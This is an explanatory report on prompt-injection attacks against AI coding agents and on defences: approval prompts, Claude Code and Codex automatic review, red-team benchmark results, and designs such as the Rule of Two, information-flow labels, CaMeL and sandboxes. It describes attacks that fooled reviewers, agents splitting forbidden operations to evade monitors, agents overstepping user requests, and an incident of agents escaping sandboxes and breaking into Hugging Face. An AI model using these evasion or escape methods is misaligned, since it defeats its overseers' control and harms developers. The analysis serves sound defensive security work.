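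Automatic review can make approval requests rare. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval and only three did under automatic review. A person has time to read three requests. However, they see only actions that the reviewer has refused and for which the agent found no alternative, so an attack that gets past the reviewer never reaches them. People may also get worse at spotting failures as failures become rarer, a problem that Wu and colleagues trace to 1983 research on automation.

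The content of the approval prompt also matters. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve each action let the assistant call the airport 88% of the time, but let it announce their travels publicly only 21% of the time. They could distinguish between these actions because the prompts described the consequences. A coding agent's prompt often shows only a command, and in GhostApproval it showed the wrong file. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't. Wu and colleagues propose previewing which files an action will touch. They found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, but they say the benefit of previews still needs testing.

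An approval prompt can't list the effects of a command before it runs. A request to build a project looks harmless even if one of its dependencies contains a malicious script. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that lets the agent work but holds back its changes until the developer accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the developer could still reject it. Holding back changes doesn't protect secrets, because nobody can take back a leaked key, so the system has to control access to sensitive files before the agent reads them.

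## The case for agents that resist hostile content, and how they test

In most zero-click attacks the attacker deceives the agent rather than the developer, so one response is to make the agent harder to deceive. The companies behind Claude Code and Codex train their models to ignore planted instructions. They also have a second model check risky actions, because developers approve nearly every action they are asked to review. In tests from 2025 and 2026, attack success rates against coding agents ranged from 0% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the attacks tested.

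### The agent as a victim of social engineering

Social engineering is the security term for manipulating people instead of breaking software. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering in which the victim is a model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why. An early attack could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a command to AI agents. Models often obeyed because their training had not prepared them for hostile text. As models became less likely to obey such commands, attackers began giving them reasons to comply.

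OpenAI gives the example of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email refers to a meeting the week before, lists some routine chores for a company restructuring, and then says that the recipient's AI assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

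According to OpenAI, filters that sort incoming text into malicious and harmless usually miss such an email. It looks harmless unless the reader knows that the meeting never happened or that the compliance system belongs to somebody else. OpenAI compares the filter's job to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The agent at least has the user's request as context, which is one reason to put the defence in the agent. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse.

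eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how the company extends this training for its Atlas browser. One model learns by trial and error to write successful attacks. When it finds a new kind, OpenAI trains the agent to resist that kind too. This lets the agent practise before criminals find the same trick, though only on tricks that the attacking model can discover.

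OpenAI doesn't claim that training is enough. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but also caps the refunds, because some customers will lie successfully. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls that comparison misleading, and in two respects it is. Someone who falls for a scam email usually knows that another person wrote it. The models that Ye and colleagues studied could mistake a stranger's text for the user's own words, which is a more basic error than believing a lie. Also, every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, while a company's employees don't all fall for the same email. Still, the comparison fits the attacks that work best against current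 agents, because those attacks tend to offer plausible advice.

There is a good argument for making agents resist hostile content even if companies also limit what agents can reach. An agent that needs outside information must have some opening to the outside, and someone or something has to judge what passes through it. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point in a September 2026 essay, which Crosley discusses in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Green does not find it reassuring, because agents produce too much data for people to read, so the judge has to be another model that the user must trust.

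### Automatic review in Claude Code

Claude Code's automatic review has one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. As Anthropic described the system in March 2026, it works like this:

1. A tool returns some text, such as a file, a web page or the output of a command. Before the agent sees it, a probe scans it for attempts to take over the agent. If the probe finds one, the agent still gets the text, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for.
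2. The agent proposes an action. Reading and searching files need no review. Edits inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect them later. Most other actions go to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
3. The classifier's first stage answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same material, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.
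5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

The second stage makes the system tolerable to use by reducing wrongful blocks. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7% among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Because 52 cases is a small sample, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of these misses the classifier had identified the action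 as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier into approving something, and removes tool results so that planted text never reaches the classifier directly. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the project's secret settings to a website. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can block the action because the secrets are going to an address that the user never mentioned. When Anthropic tried including the missing material, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped. The drawback of leaving it out is that the classifier can't identify where the agent got an idea or a detail.

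To cause harm, planted text has to get past the probe or its warning, get the agent to follow it, and produce an action that looks safe and in line with the request. These defenses should stop crude attacks, but they help much less if the attacker can choose an action that looks like part of the task.

Edits inside the project are another gap, because the classifier doesn't check them. Liu and colleagues found that taking away an agent's terminal access did not fully protect the developer, because the agent could still write malicious calls into source code that the developer would later run. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automatic review missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the risky changes went through as file edits. The test involved agents overstepping their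 users' requests, not following planted text, so the 81% figure can't be compared directly with attack success rates.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies first on its sandbox, and commands that stay inside it run without review. A separate agent judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the main agent keeps the same file and network limits as before, and the only change is who answers its requests. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, it explains why, and Codex usually finds another way to continue.

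Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic requests from hijacked agents. It refused 99.3% of those that would have run an attacker's code, stolen secrets or uploaded data. When they added destructive deletions and tampering, it refused 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses not very serious. They warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee and report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also doesn't check actions that stay within the sandbox, so it can't catch harm such as a backdoor written into the project's code.

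### The Trajectory Labs and Apollo tests

The most favourable results come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in mid-July. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or stolen login details.

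| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with automatic review | 0% (none of 720 attempts) |
| Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

If the average of 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks themselves, which left automatic review almost nothing to stop. The test is therefore strong evidence for Anthropic's training but very weak evidence for its classifier.

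The reverse is true for Codex. With full access, about 137 of 720 attacks succeeded, and auto-review reduced that to 42. That is a clear improvement, but it still left 31% of the original number, whereas the reviewer had missed only 0.7% of the main attack types in OpenAI's own test. Trajectory Labs may have written more convincing attacks. The agents also used browser tools from an MCP server, which the Codex sandbox doesn't cover, so some harmful actions may never have triggered a review.

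Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to every model in the results. Attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make the zero more impressive. But Anthropic could have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in later models, and the attacks did not change in response to the new models' defences. Because the test used browser tools, it is a better guide to agents that browse the web than to agents that read a poisoned repository. OpenAI updated auto-review shortly before the results came out, so its current rate may differ.

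Willison responded to the zero by writing, "I would love to believe that Anthropic have indeed solved this problem".

Apollo Research, an AI safety company that also worked with Anthropic, tested the classifier more directly. Over two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

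Apollo's test started from actions that were already harmful, so the 7% doesn't measure how often planted text would succeed against Claude Code. An attacker would first have to hijack the agent. Multiplying the two rates would understate the risk if the model and the classifier fail on the same attacks, and a request that looks like ordinary work could get past both.

The models themselves also seem to be getting better at resisting attacks during coding tasks. Digital Applied (2026) cites two figures from the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Attacks that adapted to the target succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

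### Attacks that automatic review let through

The AI Now Institute's demonstration, described earlier, got past automatic review in both Claude Code and Codex. AI Now opposes the rush to use AI for cyber defence, and built the demonstration to support that position. The institute added a malicious program to a copy of an open-source library, along with documentation that presented the program as part of the library's security checks. When a user asked either agent to test the library's security, the agent ran the program without asking for approval.

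The documentation recommended the check to contributors, as real documentation often does, and gave the agent no suspicious orders. The agents inspected the program before running it and judged it safe, which shows that a model can't reliably establish what a program does by looking it over. In some runs, Sonnet 5 ran the program despite noticing that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 ran it despite noticing that it did not match the source code supplied with it.

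AI Now wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The brief reports that the attack succeeded many times but gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. AI Now told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although their disclosure policies exclude attacks of this kind, and the brief reports no fix.

Anthropic's design probably helps explain the result. The classifier receives the user's request for a security test and the agent's proposed security check, which match. It can't detect that the idea for the check came from a stranger's documentation, because Anthropic withholds such text from it.

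In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past automatic review without planting any instructions. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how Claude Code downloaded some files, refused to run a suspicious program among them, and wrote its own script instead. The script looked harmless but unintentionally loaded the attacker's code from the download. A script can therefore be unsafe even if the agent wrote it. In a few runs Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the malicious process, but automatic review blocked the clean-up.

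Rehberger's attack worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three and four of five. With so few runs, four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The target was Opus 5, one of the three models with a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test. The results are consistent, because that test measured whether models follow planted instructions, and Rehberger's attacks contained none. But a developer who reads the test's "0%" will probably assume it covers both kinds of attack.

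According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. It called automatic review a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, and said it doesn't expect the classifier to catch chains of individually harmless steps. That position is sensible, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's use of the 0% figure to promote the feature. In early September Anthropic narrowed what automatic review approves. It is unclear from the release notes whether the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

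An agent may also try to get around a reviewer when no attacker is involved. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each required an operation a monitor forbade. Given three attempts, some agents got past the monitor in up to 88% of cases, for example by splitting the operation into several steps. Anthropic's limit of three consecutive blocks should make repeated attempts like these harder.

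### Academic tests

Academic researchers have mostly found much higher rates. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the rates of 41% to 84% given earlier. They took attack commands from an open collection that companies use to test their defences, and removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions. They presented each attack in the poisoned instruction file as a mandatory first step "for debugging purposes". They also let the agents run commands without approval, which favoured the attacker. The models included Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

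Vaughan (2026) describes IssueTrojanBench, which plants attacks in the issues that developers ask agents to work on. One type of attack disguised a malicious package as something the project needed, and 96.6% of these attempts succeeded across the agents tested. The main finding is that any protection came mainly from the model's own refusals, not the harness. This fits the Trajectory Labs results for Claude, although the rates are very different.

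The most informative study, by Fu, Wu and colleagues in *CARI* (October 2026), looked at attackers who control a running service that the victim's software depends on, such as another team's server. The developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent contacts the service, which returns an error message with malicious advice on how to fix the problem. This attacker needs more access than a stranger who posts an issue, but the agent can't ignore the message, because reading errors is part of the job.

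The researchers tried ten attacks on five models in four programming languages, with 15 runs of each combination. In a simple research harness, 2,845 of the 3,000 attempts succeeded (94.8%). Attacks on commercial products succeeded less often, but still worked 61.3% of the time against Codex with the small model GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% of the time against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

Two further experiments help explain why the rates are so high. In the first, the researchers kept the malicious text identical and changed only where the agent found it:

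| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project documentation | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log related to the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message in reply to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

So a sentence that rarely works as an attack when placed in a document can work almost every time in an error message. A benchmark that plants its attacks in documents could give very misleading results for an agent used mostly for debugging.

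In the second experiment, Fu and colleagues took three attacks that the commercial products had mostly or entirely blocked and replaced the explicit commands with vaguer, routine-sounding advice that had the same goal. The success rate of an attack that changed file permissions rose from 0% to 46.7% on Codex and 40% on Claude Code. For an attack that gave the attacker lasting access, it rose from 0% to 33.3% on Codex and 40% on Claude Code. The products apparently detected suspicious wording better than suspicious actions.

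A general warning that error messages might contain unsafe instructions did little to protect Sonnet 4.5 in the research harness, where attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time. A strict policy that listed forbidden kinds of action cut this to 6%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable harmless requests. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 20.7%, too few for the policy to be usable. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* benchmark also checks for false alarms by mixing ten harmless cases with 35 attacks. Its April 2026 runs, which included a defensive prompt, produced none, so caution doesn't always block this many harmless requests.

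### Why the results disagree

Some tests use fixed attacks and others let the attacker adapt, but this common explanation can't fully account for the differing results. Anthropic's rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from adaptive attacks, while the fixed texts that Liu and colleagues used succeeded up to 84% of the time. Adapting can still matter a great deal. *42 Ways to Hack Your Coding Agent* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a research review by Maloyan and Namiot, which found that adaptive attacks got past leading defences 78% to 93% of the time.

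The age of the model probably explains more. Fu and colleagues published in October 2026 but tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, which are older or smaller than the models in the Trajectory Labs test, so their rates are not good estimates for Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AI Now's demonstration worked on Sonnet 5, which had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test, so hostile text that looks plausible can still work against newer models.

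The tests also differ in what counts as success. Trajectory Labs counted only irreversible harm, whereas Fu and colleagues included collecting the machine's network address, which succeeded every time on both products but may do little harm by itself. Stealing a login key is much more worrying, and it succeeded in 60% of runs on Claude Code.

The best current models rarely obey text that openly tries to redirect them, but they do much worse when the harmful step looks like a reasonable part of the job, as in AI Now's demonstration and in Tenet's fake Sentry reports, which succeeded 85% of the time. The rewording experiment is the best evidence for this difference because it changed only the wording of the attack. It would be more convincing if somebody repeated it on the newest models.

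### What zero in 720 can show

When all 720 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate may still be above zero, but about 0.4% is a reasonable upper bound. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)^720, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. At any higher rate, at least one attempt would succeed more than 95% of the time.

But the attempts were probably not independent, because Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios ten times each. In the extreme case, where a given text either always works on a model or never does, nine of the ten runs add no information. The calculation then has to use 72 attempts instead of 720, which gives an upper bound of about 4%. The correct bound is presumably somewhere between the two, depending on how much a model's response varies from run to run. Testing three models doesn't solve this, since the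 scenarios were the same for all three. Neither bound applies to attacks unlike those in the test, such as Rehberger's.

Even a very low attack success rate adds up over many attempts. At 0.09%, the rate for Claude models with no permission checks, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent encounters is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or about 59%. At 5.83%, the rate measured for Codex with auto-review, the chance passes 50% after 12 encounters.

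An encounter here means that the agent reads a hostile text, which happens much less often than performing a task. If planted instructions appear on about one in 78,000 web addresses, as in the search that Nakibly and Babo cite, an agent reading pages at random would need to visit about 78 million pages to encounter 1,000 of them. The 59% is therefore far too high for most individual developers. It is more relevant to an attacker who can put a text in front of 1,000 agents and needs only one to follow its instructions.

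VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, an older model. In a coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and come very close to 100% long before the 200th. So attacks must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed many times in others.

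Most attacks that a developer's agent meets at random will keep failing. But if an attacker singles out a developer and rehearses the text beforehand, it may work much more often than the average rate suggests.

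## The case for assuming the agent will be hijacked and limiting what it can do

Some attacks are likely to get through, so many security researchers plan for an agent that has already been hijacked. They ask what it could still reach, and they want ordinary software to set that limit because they don't trust any model to do it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, the security firm Gray Swan and several universities, makes the fullest case for this view. It likens the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system grants the program certain permissions and checks every request that goes beyond them, so security doesn't depend on the program being trustworthy. For an agent, software called a reference monitor would compare each action with an explicit policy before the action runs. If the monitor refuses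 a hijacked agent's request to upload a key, no security violation has occurred, even though the attacker fooled the model.

The paper's evidence is partly historical. Researchers repeatedly tried to make image-recognition models withstand manipulated pictures, and attackers kept defeating their attempts. Defences built into language models have fared no better against persistent attackers. The paper supports more robust models as an extra layer but rejects using a second model as the monitor, which is roughly how automatic review works. Nobody can state exactly what such a reviewer will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the policy.

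### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long known about the confused deputy, a program that has more privileges than the person using it and is tricked by that person into misusing them. The textbook example is a compiler that is allowed to write to a company's billing records. A user who can't edit those records tells the compiler to save its output there, and the compiler overwrites them. DuneSlide followed the same pattern, since the outsider couldn't choose a folder on the developer's machine but the agent could.

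Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who it is acting for. David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy that can't be repaired in this way. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

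David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's issue could then propose a change to a public project, as the stranger could, but could not open the team's cloud account.

David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right. This should help less with coding agents, since attackers can make their failed attempts on their own copy of the agent.

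### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. GitHub's official MCP server combined all three. It could read public issues, which anyone could write, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private data.

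Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison considers outbound communication the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful, and he praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for restricting it. This ChatGPT setting became available in June 2026 and limits outbound requests with fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgment. Planted text can still reach the model and distort an answer.

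After Anthropic published its models' perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied with a case that seemed hard for any automatic review to catch. A package's documentation says to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious, but the instruction looks like thousands of legitimate ones. Willison responded by putting more effort into running agents where they have no data or tools that could do harm.

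The trifecta covers only theft, so an agent that meets Willison's condition could still delete files or write a backdoor. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

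Meta describes an internal coding agent that keeps B and C and gives up A. The harness filters everything the agent reads by who wrote it, and people correct the filter's mistakes. This could suit a company working on its own private code, but it is of little use to the maintainers of a public project, whose bug reports come from strangers.

An agent can also change its combination during a session. It might research a problem on the open web and then permanently lose its outside connection before it accesses internal systems. That prevents theft, but anything hostile it read on the web is still in its context window when it starts editing the company's code.

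If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, for example by a person who approves the agent's actions. Meta concedes that people may confirm a warning blindly, as most of Anthropic's testers did. If a tired supervisor does this, the agent meets the rule's requirement but isn't effectively supervised.

### Labelling what the agent reads

The Rule of Two applies to whole sessions. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, tracks individual pieces of data and what they influence. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it to agents. They work for Microsoft, which sells several. In its simplest form, the rule has three parts:

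1. Label every input T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The user's request is T and a stranger's issue is U.
2. Give anything derived from several inputs their combined label. If ⊔ means "combined with", then T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U.
3. Allow a consequential call to a tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ only if L(*f*) ⊔ L(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(*a*ₙ) = T. Here L(*f*) is the label on the decision to call the tool, which comes from everything the model had in front of it at the time.

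The rule blocks a tool call if any untrusted data went into the choice of the tool or any of its arguments. It doesn't depend on whether a text looks malicious, so making the text more plausible doesn't help an attacker. This is the rule's main advantage over the defences in the previous section, which did worst against plausible text.

Nobody can reliably tell which sentences in the context window influenced what the model wrote. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so one untrusted web page makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that labels marking data as untrusted may soon cover everything and stop being useful. Researchers are trying to measure how much each input affected an output, but this remains an open problem.

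A second set of labels protects secrets. Each piece of data carries a list of people who may read it, and combined data keeps only the names that appear on every list. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one file and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both. The agent can send data only to people on that data's list. A hijacked agent therefore can't openly send the team's files to an outsider, though the labels don't prevent the hijack itself.

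### One public issue, step by step

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to fix an issue that a stranger wrote on a public project, then to open a pull request.

| Step | Label on the decision | What the strict rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the issue | T, because the maintainer named it | Allows it; the text comes back as U |
| Search and read source files | U, because the issue suggests where to look | Allows it, since reading alone changes nothing |
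| Edit the code | U | Allows it in a disposable copy, blocks it in the maintainer's own folder |
| Run the tests | U, and the edited code is U too | Allows it in a sealed sandbox, blocks it elsewhere |
| Open the pull request | U | Blocks it |

The verdicts on editing and testing depend on what the policy counts as consequential. An edit to a copy that the harness will throw away has no consequences yet, but the same edit in the maintainer's folder might have some, because other programs use the files there.

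The agent ends up with a tested fix that it can't deliver. It would also be blocked if the issue were an honest bug report, as most are. The maintainer can review the finished change and open the pull request, which takes little time but means the agent can't clear a list of bugs overnight.

The maintainer could also read the issue first and declare it trusted, which security researchers call endorsement. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten chores. Endorsing the email takes one decision, whereas approving the resulting actions takes ten. To endorse a GitHub issue, the maintainer would have to read the raw text, and even then a well-written attack could look like a normal bug report.

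Willison and Bista's rule is more lenient here. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so the agent could open the pull request from an account with no more rights than a stranger's. The secrecy labels would still have to apply. If the agent had also read a private repository, the harness would block a public pull request because people who aren't on that repository's list of permitted readers could see it. This check would have stopped the theft through GitHub's MCP server.

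### Fixed plans and quarantined models

Labels would be less of a burden if the model that makes the decisions never saw the untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents like this. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In one of the more restrictive designs, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In a less restrictive one, it writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives.

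CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, belongs to the second kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A separate interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter hands the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The privileged model refers to that value by name but never reads it.

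A plan might read a chat channel, find Bob's email address in it and send Bob a message. Text planted in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it, so that a policy can block sending anything to an address taken from an untrusted message. This is why the formal rule has to cover arguments as well as the choice of tool.

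This design is poorly suited to fixing bugs, because the agent can't know which files to open until somebody has read the bug report. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, because no fixed list of actions works for all possible data. Their system, FIDES, hides untrusted results from the planning model in the same way but lets the model look at one when necessary. After that, the model can't take most consequential actions. FIDES can also ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, which limits an attacker's influence to one bit.

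In the safest coding agent design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a quarantined model converts outside documentation and code into a strictly formatted description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. An attack is unlikely to get through this conversion, but the coding agent also loses every explanation and example, which are often why programmers read documentation.

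Later designs restore some of the lost capability. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the model that reads untrusted text keeps its tools, and labels determine which ones it may still use. A coding agent that has read an issue could, for example, still search the project but not publish anything. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a normal agent can start a disposable branch of itself to read the hostile text, and the branch can return only an answer from a fixed set. The branch can still pick a false answer from that set. The paper's contact address belongs to Archestra, which has a commercial interest in such controls.

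### What each limit protects after a hijack

Most developers can't install CaMeL in their coding agent, but they can restrict the agent in cruder ways. The table assumes that the attacker controls all of the model's output.

| Limit | What stays safe | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files and programs outside the permitted area | Everything inside it, including the code that the agent hands over |
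| Outbound network limits | Secrets the agent has read, if no approved address can pass them on | The power to damage or alter what the agent can reach |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Systems the credential doesn't cover, and all systems once it expires | Full use of the credential until then |
| Disposable machine | The developer's own machine and later sessions | The current session and whatever leaves it |
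| Separate agents for reading and acting | The acting agent's tools and keys | The content of the reading agent's report |

No single limit protects everything, and some do little on their own. A disposable machine that holds the company's cloud keys is still a good target, because an attacker needs only brief access to them. A sandbox with an open network connection keeps the agent out of the home directory but still lets it send out the project's source code.

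How a harness handles keys matters as much as how long they last. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft costs little. A stricter approach is to give the key to a separate program, called a proxy, instead of the agent. The proxy adds the key to approved requests. A hijacked agent can still misuse the service through the proxy, but it can't steal the key.

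GitHub combines most of these limits in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in build pipelines. One principle in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) is not to trust agents with secrets. By default, the agent has no secrets, can only read from GitHub and can reach only approved network addresses. It can propose changes but not make them. A separate job with its own narrow permissions checks the proposals and applies only the types of change that the workflow declared in advance. InfoQ (2026) adds that each agent runs in a temporary environment, so an attacker can't leave anything behind for the next run.

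One of the checks on those proposals is an AI-based search for threats, which an attacker could fool. But the separation of permissions doesn't depend on that check, so if the workflow allows only comments on issues, the worst a hijacked agent can do is write a bad comment.

Such limits also don't depend on the type of attack. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code contained no planted instructions, so training a model to ignore them would not have helped. Willison endorses Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a container or virtual machine that restricts network access and where they can't see home directories or cloud credentials. Those restrictions would have contained the attack even if nobody had foreseen it.

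### How the limits fail

A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to protect the developer, because trusted programs outside the sandbox may later run files that the agent wrote inside it, as research in 2026 showed. The sandbox designers had assumed that writing to the project folder was harmless. The Git flaw mentioned earlier, which Cursor has fixed, was one example.

Lists of approved network addresses rest on another shaky assumption, that anyone who can receive data at an approved address can be trusted. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default reach only certain domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own, where an attacker could receive stolen files through an ordinary customer account. The EchoLeak attack had exploited the same weakness at Microsoft a year earlier.

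Information can also leak through an agent's choices. Claude's web tool refused to visit addresses that the model had made up, so that the model couldn't put a secret in one. But the tool did follow links on pages it had already opened, and a researcher built a site where the links Claude chose revealed the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow those links. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in FIDES, which tracks the data itself but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions.

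Splitting the work between agents fails as a defence if they communicate in free text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested groups of agents that each used CaMeL separately. In one case, the coordinating agent read a hostile website and copied part of its text into an instruction for a messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole instruction and planned to send the attacker's link. Every successful attack worked this way, and none succeeded when the agents passed the labels along with the text.

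Labels can also disappear between sessions. A coding agent might read a hostile issue, write a "lesson" from it into the project's instruction file, and treat that lesson as trusted in a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that untrusted text can have effects through direct copying, paraphrase, the decisions it causes, and an agent's long-term memory. The paper's system found more of these connections than FIDES did across 400 test scenarios, but it analyzes records after the event, so it can't block anything.

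Many sandboxes are also off by default. Sophos, a security vendor, notes that this is true of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. OpenClaw's developers themselves warn that its container "is not a perfect security boundary".

A more basic objection is that a capable enough agent will escape any container. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, makes this hard to dismiss. OpenAI was training and evaluating agents with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to communicate with each other and send requests to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, with no outside attacker directing them.

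*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's containment broke established principles. The package service could make unauthorised requests, and it connected runs that should have been isolated. That diagnosis seems right, but a defender of sandboxes could say the same after any escape, so it doesn't show that a sound container can be built in practice. Coding agents also need packages, and a service that supplies them is among the hardest things to remove.

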